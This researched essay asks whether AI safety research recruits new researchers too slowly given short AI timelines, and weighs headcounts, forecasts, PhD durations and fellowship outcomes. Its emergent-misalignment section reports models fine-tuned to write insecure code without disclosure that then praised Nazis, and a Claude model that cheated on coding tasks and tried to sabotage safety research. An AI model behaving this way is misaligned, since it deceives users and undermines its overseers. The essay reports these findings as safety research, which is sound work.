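# Is research-led growth of the AI safety field too slow under short AI timelines?

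## What is the disagreement about?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, and the AI safety field is the people who work on it. Some are technical researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, test them for dangerous abilities and understand what happens inside them. Others work on policy, governance and advocacy. Many people in the field want it to grow but disagree about how. One view is that the best way to recruit talented people is to publish excellent research, which will attract them to the field. The usual objection is that this takes too long, because AI that transforms the world may be only a few years away. The disagreement is mostly about technical researchers.

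Direct research is work on the safety problems themselves. Field-building, which some funders call capacity-building, aims to increase the number or ability of people in the field. It includes outreach, which gets people interested through talks, student groups, introductory courses, writing and media. It also includes training programmes, which are structured courses or mentored fellowships, usually weeks to months long, that prepare people for safety work. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes examples of both, such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team for outreach and MATS, a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, for training.

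The standard case for field-building is the multiplier argument. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) argues that if you spend a little time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for life, instead of spending that time on direct work yourself, you almost double your impact. Bergal makes capacity-building grants at the funder Coefficient Giving and so has a stake in the answer, but acknowledges that this depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade people as talented as you are. It also depends on how long the friend's work can matter. If a recruit needs five years to become useful, a forty-year career leaves 35 years of useful work, but only one year if safety research can only make a difference for the next six.

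### How big is the field?

In 2022 the AI safety field had the equivalent of about 400 people working full time, about 300 of them in technical work. By September 2025 the total was about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy.

The same person compiled both figures. For the 2025 count, the compiler used web search and an AI research tool to list about 70 technical organisations and 45 to 50 others, then made an informed guess at each one's headcount from its team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its published work. An exponential curve fitted to the technical figures for 2010 to 2025 gives growth of 21% a year. At that rate, the technical field would double in a little over three and a half years and have just over 900 people at the end of 2027.

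The true growth rate may well be higher. The compiler gave each organisation its present headcount for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. This inflates the early counts and so understates growth. An increase from 300 technical staff in 2022 to 600 in 2025 is about 26% a year, but this comparison overstates growth because the later list is more thorough.

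The bigger weakness is that the count covers only people at organisations known for AI safety. It leaves out academics who work on safety problems in ordinary computer science departments, company researchers who split their time, and many Chinese institutes. Some entries are too low. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is listed with ten people, but a member of the centre counts 18. Other entries are too high, and one organisation appears twice. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 people who took courses at BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now have full-time AI safety jobs. Unless BlueDot has taught almost the entire field, either the count of 1,100 is too low or BlueDot defines safety jobs much more broadly.

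Nobody seems to have published an equivalent count for 2026. The closest figure is an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations that 80,000 Hours cites, that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 other fellows will receive training during the year. That is more than three times the technical headcount of 2025, but fellowships are not jobs, and one person can do several.

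### The case for leading with research

Research-led growth happens when published research draws people into the field. The strongest case for relying on it is that a good paper shows a problem is real, because readers can examine the failure in a working system instead of taking someone's word for it. On this view, the paper also shows that the problem is tractable, because somebody has made progress, and it gives newcomers methods, data and open questions to start from. It also reaches able people who would ignore advocacy or be put off by it.

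In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the Montreal AI professor David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics regarded people worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares this suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". People with that reaction are unlikely to join a student group or finish an introductory course, but they do read papers in their own area. The philosopher Toby Ord remarked in 2014 that early research can win academic credibility.

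Dafoe (2020) gives the clearest statement of the view in *AI Governance*. He described what he called the field-building model of research, on which supporting research is valuable mostly because it enlarges the field and gives its members insight, connections and authority. He concluded that, "ironically", it may still be best for most of them to "focus on producing good research products". Dafoe was writing about governance, where authority with officials matters a lot, but the reasoning carries over to machine learning, where people also judge one another by their publications.

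Others take intermediate positions. 80,000 Hours tells people with exceptional promise in direct work that this work could also be their best opportunity to build the field, if they take teaching and mentoring seriously. Bergal accepts that direct work can create evidence that an area contains important work to do, but thinks many recent hires at research organisations would achieve more by founding or shaping a field-building organisation.

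Some evidence on how much research helps with recruiting comes from Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on catastrophic risks. Bergal reports that 60% of them put a programme or organisation that the funder supported among the four main influences on their careers. University groups came first, at 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, which is mostly argument, got 11%. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, got 3%, and most of those respondents named its bootcamps. No technical paper appears among the common answers. These results count against the research-first claim, but less than they first appear to, because the funder surveyed people it could identify, and people who came to safety through a machine learning conference were less likely to be on its list. The survey is also three years old.

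Interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations go on inside a neural network, has surged, even among established language researchers. So a research agenda can attract many people, but it is hard to tell how much of the interest came from the papers and how much from the money behind them. Transformer quotes Saphra and a co-author on the attractions: students need advisors, funders need grant recipients, and "there is free pizza". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge to the preferences of the AI company Anthropic and of associated grantmakers.

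A short history of the field, *How did the AI safety talent pipeline come to work so well*, recommends drawing talent to a new AI problem by broadcasting the case for it and identifying concrete lines of work, developing a base of skilled early practitioners, and bringing in many people who are already inclined to help. Research can supply the lines of work and the practitioners, while broadcasting the case and bringing in many people are mostly outreach. The open question seems to me to be how long each part takes, rather than whether research or outreach is better.

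### The objection

Two more terms are necessary here. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of scientific progress. Lead time is the time from a recruiting effort to the recruit's first useful work. The objection to research-led growth then has four steps:

1. Published research brings people into the field mainly through PhDs and publication cycles.
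2. That route has a lead time of years.
3. Transformative AI may arrive sooner than that.
4. So the people whom today's research attracts will arrive too late to help.

The objection is about how long it takes the field to gain researchers, which is a separate issue from how long it takes to publish results. Impatience with academic publishing is common among safety researchers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described how someone expecting a takeoff within two years might feel: "We can't be standing around writing." But a three-month delay at a conference matters little to recruitment if someone who reads the paper then spends five years on a doctorate.

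The first step is open to doubt. Machine learning researchers post their papers online before peer review, and Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big conference papers on Twitter already. A working engineer can read one of these papers and change jobs without going through a university. The second step is weaker for anyone who does useful research during a PhD.

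The fourth step also doesn't fully follow from the third. If transformative AI *may* come first, then recruits only may be too late. How much that matters depends on one's timeline, meaning a probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. Here, a timeline is short if its median falls within about five years. Ord argues for a broad distribution, and with a broad distribution even slow recruitment keeps some of its value.

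### How short are timelines now?

In November 2026, several prominent AI forecasts moved to much earlier dates. Much of this was a response to a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

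In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even using their most aggressive model. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will more likely than not arrive in 2027. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

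These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues checked them with several simple extrapolations, most of which point to 2027 and one to mid-2028. Their agreement is limited evidence, because many of the inputs concern a single company, and the group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Still, a student who reads a paper today and starts a five-year PhD next autumn will finish in 2032, so the forecasts would have to be years too early for that student to finish in time.

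Others have moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in the Defense One news article *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects it by 2030. Cotra and Patel both rely on the METR report, so their views, unlike Sentinel's, are not independent.

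Larger panels expected slower progress, at least before that report. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, said 2028, and the public said 2037. Doing these tasks requires far less capability than replacing the best researchers.

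### What should the field do instead?

People who accept some version of the objection go in three directions.

One option is to recruit faster. Bergal, replying to a comment on the essay, says that "in many cases" people do useful work less than a year after they first get engaged, including some university students. Bergal therefore thinks most capacity-building still looks very good under very short timelines, except work with much younger people, such as high school students. If Bergal is right, the objection counts against the PhD route but not against most field-building. However, Bergal's claim is a grantmaker's impression of the people who succeeded, and it doesn't give the average time people take to do useful work.

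Another option is to choose quality over headcount. 80,000 Hours notes that talent is often heavy-tailed, meaning the top performers produce far more than their peers, and that employers often find a wide gap between their best candidate and the next. On this view, a field with little time left should look for a few excellent people, above all research leads, who set a research agenda and can supervise others. Quality and headcount can be compared using quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), which weight each year of research by the researcher's ability and the relevance of the work. Recruiting better people slowly is worthwhile only if they are good enough to make up for the years they miss. The break-even quality ratio is how many times better a late recruit must be to contribute as much as an early one.

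In an interview that Bergal appended to the essay, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, describes MATS and Redwood as two philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done, and finds it "very unclear" which is better. MATS trains large numbers of newcomers under many mentors, while Redwood is a small research group. Shlegeris adds that any rule of thumb that would have led people not to work on MATS early on has turned out badly.

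The last option is to do direct work now and stop counting on growth. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Bergal's essay expects AI to surpass top experts in 2028 and would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment, because they expect AI systems to overtake newcomers at research. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that newcomers no longer need five years of experience when AI models can fill gaps in their knowledge.

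Direct work can also be policy advocacy. Lifland and colleagues respond to a 2027 date by calling for an industry-wide pause or substantial slowdown in frontier AI development, rather than for more papers or recruits. An international agreement would follow. If that succeeded, it would lengthen the timelines the objection depends on, and slow recruiting methods would regain some of their value.

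## How long does it take for a paper to bring in a researcher?

The time depends mostly on who reads the paper. Someone who already does machine learning research can publish follow-up work within months. A student who responds by applying for a PhD will probably need more than six years to graduate, although they may produce useful research before then. The objection that research-led growth is too slow is strongest if most recruits take the PhD route.

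### How long each stage takes

The first step is to do the research. According to Transformer, getting publishable results in biology or astrophysics can take an entire six-year PhD, but experiments in AI are quick. Soligo (2025) describes experiments on how extra training can make language models misbehave, in which each training run took between a few minutes and an hour on a single chip. Choosing the experiments, checking the results and writing them up take much longer, and nobody seems to have published typical figures for how long. In the fastest projects described below, the whole process took less than four months.

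Authors then usually post a preprint, which anyone can read online before other scientists have reviewed it. Peer review is slower. One safety paper in *Nature* took seven months from submission to acceptance and almost two more to be published, in January 2026. Conferences are quicker than journals, but neither delays recruitment much if readers act on the preprint.

We know least about how long readers take to decide to change topic. A PhD student between projects might decide in an afternoon, while a professor with grants to fulfil might take years.

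Training is the stage that can take longest. The median new computer science PhD in the US in 2024 had started the doctoral programme 5.7 years earlier, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, which draws on a survey by the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The median was 6.8 years from the start of graduate school, which for some people includes a master's degree elsewhere. Both figures leave out people who dropped out. A student who reads a paper this month and starts a PhD next autumn would finish in mid-2033 at the median, about a year later than if the PhD took five years. British doctorates usually take three or four years, so a student in London might finish around 2031.

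### Students, switchers and engineers

When a student starts a PhD because of a paper, the lead time ends with their first useful piece of research. That can come years before the degree, because machine learning students spend much of their doctorates writing papers. If this student's first good safety paper came at the end of the second year, it would appear in 2029. That is still too late on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but not if transformative AI arrives in the 2030s. This leaves aside whether a doctorate makes someone a better researcher. Gleave thinks more people entering AI safety should do one.

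A PhD student or working researcher who switches topic can skip most of the wait. They already know how to run experiments and usually have some computing power, and a student may only have to persuade a supervisor. Both still have to read the new literature and do a first project.

An engineer who joins a safety team doesn't need a doctorate either, but has to find a vacancy, get hired, work out a notice period and learn the team's code. That probably takes between a few months and a year, though nobody seems to have measured it. Higher pay also draws engineers to jobs rather than universities. The average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary for technical staff at OpenAI, according to Transformer. A paper can interest an engineer in safety work but can't create a vacancy. Places in training programmes are scarce too. Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold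 in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

The premise that recruits need years of PhD study applies only to students, and even they do research during those years.

### What switching costs

Researchers who change topic give up some of their expertise. Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, tried to measure the loss using millions of scientific papers and patents. They estimated how far each paper was from a researcher's earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the researcher had cited before. Papers closest to the earlier work had roughly a 7% chance of being among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 2% for those furthest from it. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

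People may change field because their old work was going badly, which would make switching look more harmful than it is. The COVID-19 pandemic helps to isolate the effect of switching, because it drew in researchers from many fields at once for reasons that had little to do with how their careers were going. COVID-19 papers were highly cited overall, but they did worse the further their authors had moved from their previous work. The pandemic is also the closest thing in the data to a short AI timeline, since the problem was sudden and urgent, and researchers couldn't spend years retraining before working on it.

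The causes of the pivot penalty are still uncertain. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of a version with an earlier title praised the data but raised other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields and thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting.

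For AI safety, a lot depends on how different the work is from what the recruit did before. A machine learning researcher who switches from making models more accurate to studying why they misbehave keeps the same tools and cites many of the same papers, while a physicist has to make a bigger change. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research reduces catastrophic risk, so a switcher's little-cited safety paper could still do more good than a well-cited paper on another topic.

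### The rise in safety papers

The number of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, has risen very fast. It would probably have risen slowly if research brought people in mainly through new PhDs.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety papers as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
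| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

For these figures, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used the title and abstract of every accepted paper to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, while the field's technical staff only doubled.

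Some of the difference is probably relabelling. The classifier applied the same rubric to every year, but it used only titles and abstracts, so researchers who began to describe their usual work as safety work could enter the count without changing what they did. The compilers concede that the boundary with neighbouring classes is fuzzy. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers are about interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness (making models hold up against inputs designed to fool them) or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Adversarial robustness was a busy academic topic long before most of the people working on it became interested in catastrophic risk. The papers also weren't scored for their relevance to such risks.

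Relabelling probably does not explain all of the growth. Tests for dangerous capabilities and studies of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, were almost absent in the early years and have since become regular topics, though they total only 89 papers.

Most of the new papers come from outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on the compilers' list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the compilers could retrieve had one. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, which would not change these shares much. Authors credited Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in only 120 papers across all years, so the field's main funder did not directly pay for most of this work. The staff count leaves out academics in ordinary computer science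 departments, which helps explain why staff numbers grew so much more slowly.

The number of papers jumped from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024. Work on many of the 2024 papers must have begun within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Hardly anyone could have applied for a PhD, started it and had a paper accepted that quickly, so most of the increase must have come from people who could already write conference papers and who changed their topic, or at least how they described it. They may have been responding to ChatGPT more than to any safety paper.

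Nobody seems to have matched author names across years to see how many safety authors had previously published only on other subjects. So the count supports the claim that a research area can grow much faster than PhD training alone would allow, but not the stronger claim that safety papers caused the growth.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability took several years to grow. *Zoom In*, published in March 2020 by Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, argued that researchers could reverse-engineer small groups of connected neurons, called circuits, inside a network that recognises images. In December 2021, Olah's new group at Anthropic extended the approach to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. By 2023, interpretability had overtaken adversarial robustness as the largest safety topic at the three conferences. Interpretability accounts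 for 657 papers from 2019 to 2026, or 28% of all the safety papers, but that count includes other kinds of interpretability, so fewer papers followed from the circuits work.

Three years from the first article to the top of the list is shorter than the median doctorate. But reaching the top was a low bar, because there were only 101 safety papers of any kind in 2023. A larger group of researchers entered the field afterwards, and by 2024 it included established language researchers. According to Transformer, demand for advisors had pushed some of them into the topic, which suggests that students took it up before their supervisors did.

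Some language researchers complain that the trainees "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its own work in the area. A topic can attract many researchers even when other topics need them more, and a field that relies on research to attract people has limited control over where they go.

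### Emergent misalignment

A much faster case began by accident, when Betley, Tan and colleagues were following up an earlier project on whether language models can describe their own learned behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes that it didn't disclose to the user. When they asked this model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no. It also praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions unrelated to code were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a computer security class.

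"Emergent Misalignment" came out as a preprint in February 2025. When Betley and colleagues presented it at ICML on 15 July, they listed four follow-up papers and two blog posts. All four papers had appeared in June, less than four months after the preprint. In that time, researchers had read the preprint, decided to work on it, run their experiments and written them up.

But most of the people who wrote those papers were not new to AI safety. One paper included Jan Betley and Owain Evans from the original team. Edward Turner and Anna Soligo were lead authors on two others, working with Neel Nanda, the head of interpretability at Google DeepMind. They were MATS fellows when they wrote one of these, the study that produced improved versions of the misaligned models. The fourth, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), came from researchers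 at OpenAI and later passed peer review at ICLR. In those first months, the preprint mainly redirected people who were already in the field or training to join it.

Training programmes also contributed to the original result. Daniel Tan, one of the paper's lead authors, did the work as a MATS fellow, so it would be hard to divide the credit for the later growth between the paper and the programme that helped produce it.

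The work spread quickly partly because it was easy to extend. The original paper's code and data were public. Turner and colleagues then found the effect in models with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), where earlier work had needed 32 billion, and their misaligned models gave coherent answers 99% of the time instead of 67%. A researcher could now contribute with one rented chip. Companies with far larger resources also took an interest. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes how Anthropic researchers let a Claude model learn to cheat on coding tasks, under conditions close to the company's normal training. The model became broadly misaligned and tried to sabotage safety research.

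Evidence of wider uptake is easier to find in 2026. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) produced the effect just by putting examples in the prompt, which the original team had tried without success. None of the 12 authors had worked on the original paper. Their paper appeared at a language conference in July, 17 months after the original preprint, though they must have finished the work earlier. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites research on subjects as far from coding as aesthetic preferences. The MATS page for the original paper gives its citation count as 127.

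Citations and follow-up papers don't measure how many researchers a paper recruited. Nobody appears to have counted how many of these authors were publishing on safety for the first time, or how many stayed in the field. The case shows how quickly a striking, cheap result can prompt work from researchers who already have the skills. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly papers bring in people from outside.

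### What machine learning researchers find compelling

In a 2022 study of what outsiders like to read, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory safety materials to 28 machine learning researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at the 2021 conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each item, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

*More is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, came first on all three. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last of the items rated, just behind an essay by Ajeya Cotra. The talk and the essay were both popular with people already worried about AI. The respondents wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. Gates concluded that more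 technical papers to send to such people would help, along with lists of problems they could start on immediately.

This fits the case for leading with research, but the evidence is thin. The sample was tiny, and one of the best-rated items was a talk by Gates. A commenter also pointed out that Steinhardt's posts spend little time on AI risk, so the ratings may show which texts readers found agreeable rather than which convinced them to take the risk seriously. The study didn't test whether anyone changed research topic. It also describes researchers' attitudes from around the time ChatGPT came out, which have probably changed a good deal since.

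### Speed and scrutiny

Researchers could read the emergent misalignment result more than ten months before *Nature* published a longer version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). Some had already built on the result by the time the referees reported, which changed what peer review could do.

The *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* paper shows the authors citing follow-up papers to defend their work. When one referee asked whether the effect occurred outside coding, the authors pointed to follow-up papers that had found it after training on bad medical and financial advice. The referee replied that those results were not in the paper and had not passed peer review. The same referee wanted the authors to drop the word "emergent", which has a different meaning in the study of complex systems. The authors argued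 for keeping it because other papers had built on the work, but the referee was unconvinced. When the referee criticised the small set of test questions, the authors answered that the follow-up papers were using the same ones. The name and the main test had become standard before anyone reviewed them for the journal. Another referee took the amount of follow-up work as a sign that the paper was important, and recommended acceptance.

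Other researchers later ran more thorough tests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (May 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models, both very large. It also found that stopping training early usually avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of the model's performance on the task, whereas the *Nature* paper had concluded that early stopping was unlikely to be a simple fix. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples could undo the misalignment almost at once, then traced most of this effect to differences in the length of the training responses. When the lengths were equal, models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

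The matter isn't settled. Turner and colleagues had found the effect in small models using different training data, which may explain part of the conflict. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried various training schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) and found no strong case of better alignment at a similar or lower training loss, which measures how badly a model fits its training data. In November, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still described the cause as contested. People who took up the topic in mid-2025 were building on a result whose limits became clearer only a year later. Waiting for *Nature* to publish the paper wouldn't have solved this, because the paper passed review before these tests appeared.

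Some safety researchers skip peer review and publish on LessWrong or the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Detailed discussion can start there within hours, but the posts mainly reach people who are already interested. In 2023, Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given for avoiding academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A group with that attitude can do good research, but it won't recruit many strangers. To join the Alignment Forum, people must also earn the trust of existing members, and a job in AI alignment isn't enough. According to Transformer, claims on LessWrong have also led some established academics to dismiss the people there as overconfident amateurs.

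Academic review has its own faults. Overworked reviewers increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviews, a practice ICML condemns in its ethics policy. Research from AI companies goes through a different kind of review. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Any papers that go unpublished as a result can't bring researchers into the field.

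Posting a preprint immediately and then submitting it to a conference seems the best compromise for a group that wants its research to attract people. Readers who can switch to AI safety quickly don't have to wait, and the conference paper later reaches academics who don't follow the field's forums. The submission takes extra time, which matters more the shorter the group thinks timelines are.

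## How fast do outreach and training programmes bring in researchers?

Someone who already has the right technical skills can go from applying to a mentored fellowship to finishing it in about seven months, and many fellows publish research within a few months of finishing. Outreach to people who have never thought about AI safety is less predictable, and has taken from about one year to about eight to turn them into researchers. These figures come mostly from people who succeeded and from organisations that ran or paid for the programmes, so they are better evidence of how fast recruitment can be than of how fast it usually is.

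### The case for faster recruitment

Bergal thinks there are "easy-to-execute interventions that reliably influence people's career trajectories in substantial ways", and has acted on this view. After joining Coefficient Giving in 2021, Bergal split time evenly between technical safety grants and capacity-building grants, then moved to capacity-building full time because it seemed several times as valuable, perhaps ten times. Bergal thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking have improved a lot since then. The capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

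Bergal groups the work that tends to succeed into writing and videos, local and university groups, courses and fellowships, and events. Most people who write or make videos will reach a small audience, because a few hits account for most of the effect. Programmes and events, however, can do a lot of good without being exceptional. Bergal guesses that they make people who had only read about AI safety online take a career change seriously. If so, some recruits need encouragement rather than years of study, and programmes and events can bring them in quickly.

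The main claim about speed is still Bergal's comment, posted as abergal, that many people do useful work within a year of getting involved. Another commenter added that even high school students sometimes do so. Neither defined "useful work" or gave a count.

Some of Bergal's colleagues at the funder agree. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance there, says a career grant and a fellowship "turned me into a useful contributor much faster", but that Hazell would probably have found a way into governance work eventually without them. A programme like that speeds up a career without adding a person to the field. The difference matters less when timelines are short, because a year gained could be much of the useful time left.

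Recruitment could also backfire by shortening timelines, if people the field trains go on to make AI more capable. One commenter on the essay suggested that capacity-building, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and has probably done more harm than good if you count those companies. Bergal replied that anyone who counts them should also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks. Bergal also thinks new recruits speed up AI much less now that so many other people and so much money have entered the industry. Another commenter, apparently from MATS, said that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one.

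### What the 2023 survey measures

Bergal's main quantitative evidence is Coefficient Giving's survey of 329 people. Respondents listed up to four influences without prompting, some as personal as "my partner", and the funder sorted the answers by hand. Sixty percent of respondents named something the funder supported.

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
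| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The sample favours the programmes. The funder found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building, and people found through an organisation are more likely to credit it. Respondents may also have thought of the funder's grantees because they knew who was asking. Bergal acknowledges these problems and says the team tries to correct for some of them when it uses the data.

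A bigger problem is that nearly everyone in the sample already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The survey shows that 82 of them valued a university group, but not how many other students joined one and then went into unrelated careers. Without that number, nobody can work out the chance that a group turns a member into a researcher.

Respondents might also have made the same choice without an influence they named. The same person could credit a book, a university group and a conference, when any one of them might have been enough. The published results don't show when each influence took effect. A respondent who named a university group might have joined it one year or six years before starting safety work, so the survey provides almost no information about lead times.

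It is also out of date, since it mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. The figure for MATS is low partly because the programme was new. MATS first ran in the winter of 2021–22, when university groups and 80,000 Hours had already been around for much longer. Its first four programmes had only about 157 alumni, judging by the survey response rate in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024).

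Technical papers may hardly appear in the published list partly because of how the funder grouped the answers. All university groups share one row, while a paper would have needed about five mentions by itself to be listed. The listed rows add up to fewer than 430 mentions, while 329 people with four answers each could have given 1,316. Many people probably gave fewer than four answers, and many of the missing ones must be personal, but the rest could include dozens of papers with one or two mentions each. If the funder had grouped technical papers in one row, the list would show how often people mentioned them.

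Papers may also influence people indirectly. In a career history written for Bergal, Neel Nanda says that "a fantastic mentor in Chris Olah" helped him discover that interpretability suited him. Olah's research made that mentoring possible, but Nanda might well have named Olah or Anthropic instead of a paper in a survey like this one.

80,000 Hours cites the same survey and argues that the field would have grown much less without active field-building. This is not independent support, because 80,000 Hours receives money from the funder and came second in the survey results.

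### From application to job at MATS

Even a fast route into research can take months. For the next MATS cohort, the wait between the application deadline and the first day is about four and a half months, longer than the 12-week fellowship itself. Applications closed on 6 September 2026, offers went out in November, and the fellowship starts on 19 January 2027. MATS asked applicants for written answers, two references and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced in the empirical research track then took further assessments, which could include a coding test of three to five hours. The remaining candidates applied to individual mentors, who could interview them or set more tests, and a matching process used both sides' rankings to decide who got offers.

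MATS has usually had fellows write a research plan and then present a poster at a symposium attended by people from the field. A research manager checks in regularly and helps with stalled projects. Afterwards, fellows can apply for 6 to 12 more months of funding and mentorship, and MATS says more than 80% of applicants get it. Someone who applied in September could finish the main fellowship seven months later, and the extension 13 to 19 months after first applying.

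Their lead time could be much shorter than that, because fellows do research during the programme. An example is Turner and Soligo's study of emergent misalignment, which other researchers could use straight away.

Most applicants, though, are rejected. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, about 600 reached the mentors and about 120 got offers. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of those applicants, or 26%, said they had applied before. Figures that measure lead time from a successful application leave out at least one earlier round for these people.

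Someone who first hears of MATS this month is too late to join the winter cohort. MATS ran its 2026 summer programme from June to August, so if it keeps to that calendar, this person could start in June 2027 and finish in August. That is faster than a PhD, but it could still leave little time for useful work if the timelines in the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update are right.

The best evidence of how soon fellows publish is a survey that MATS sent its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. MATS's percentages imply that 22 of the 30 respondents whose latest cohort was the seventh had published something since taking part the previous winter, so most had published within a year of starting. Of the 33 respondents from the eighth cohort, 12 had published. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to respond.

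Some safety research can't be done at this pace. MATS recently launched a residency of 6 to 24 months for problems that often need years of sustained work, such as how to oversee AI systems whose output humans can no longer review.

### What the programmes report

MATS, Anthropic and ARENA, which runs an intensive technical course in London, have published outcome figures this year. The best available figure for BlueDot comes from 80,000 Hours. None of these figures includes a control group of similar people who didn't take part.

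| Programme | Length | Latest reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, plus an optional extension | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Over 65% of fellows published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full time |
| ARENA 8.0 | 5 weeks | 6 of 26 finishers had safety jobs lined up, all arranged before the course |
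| BlueDot Impact | Courses | Nearly 1,000 former participants have full-time AI safety jobs |

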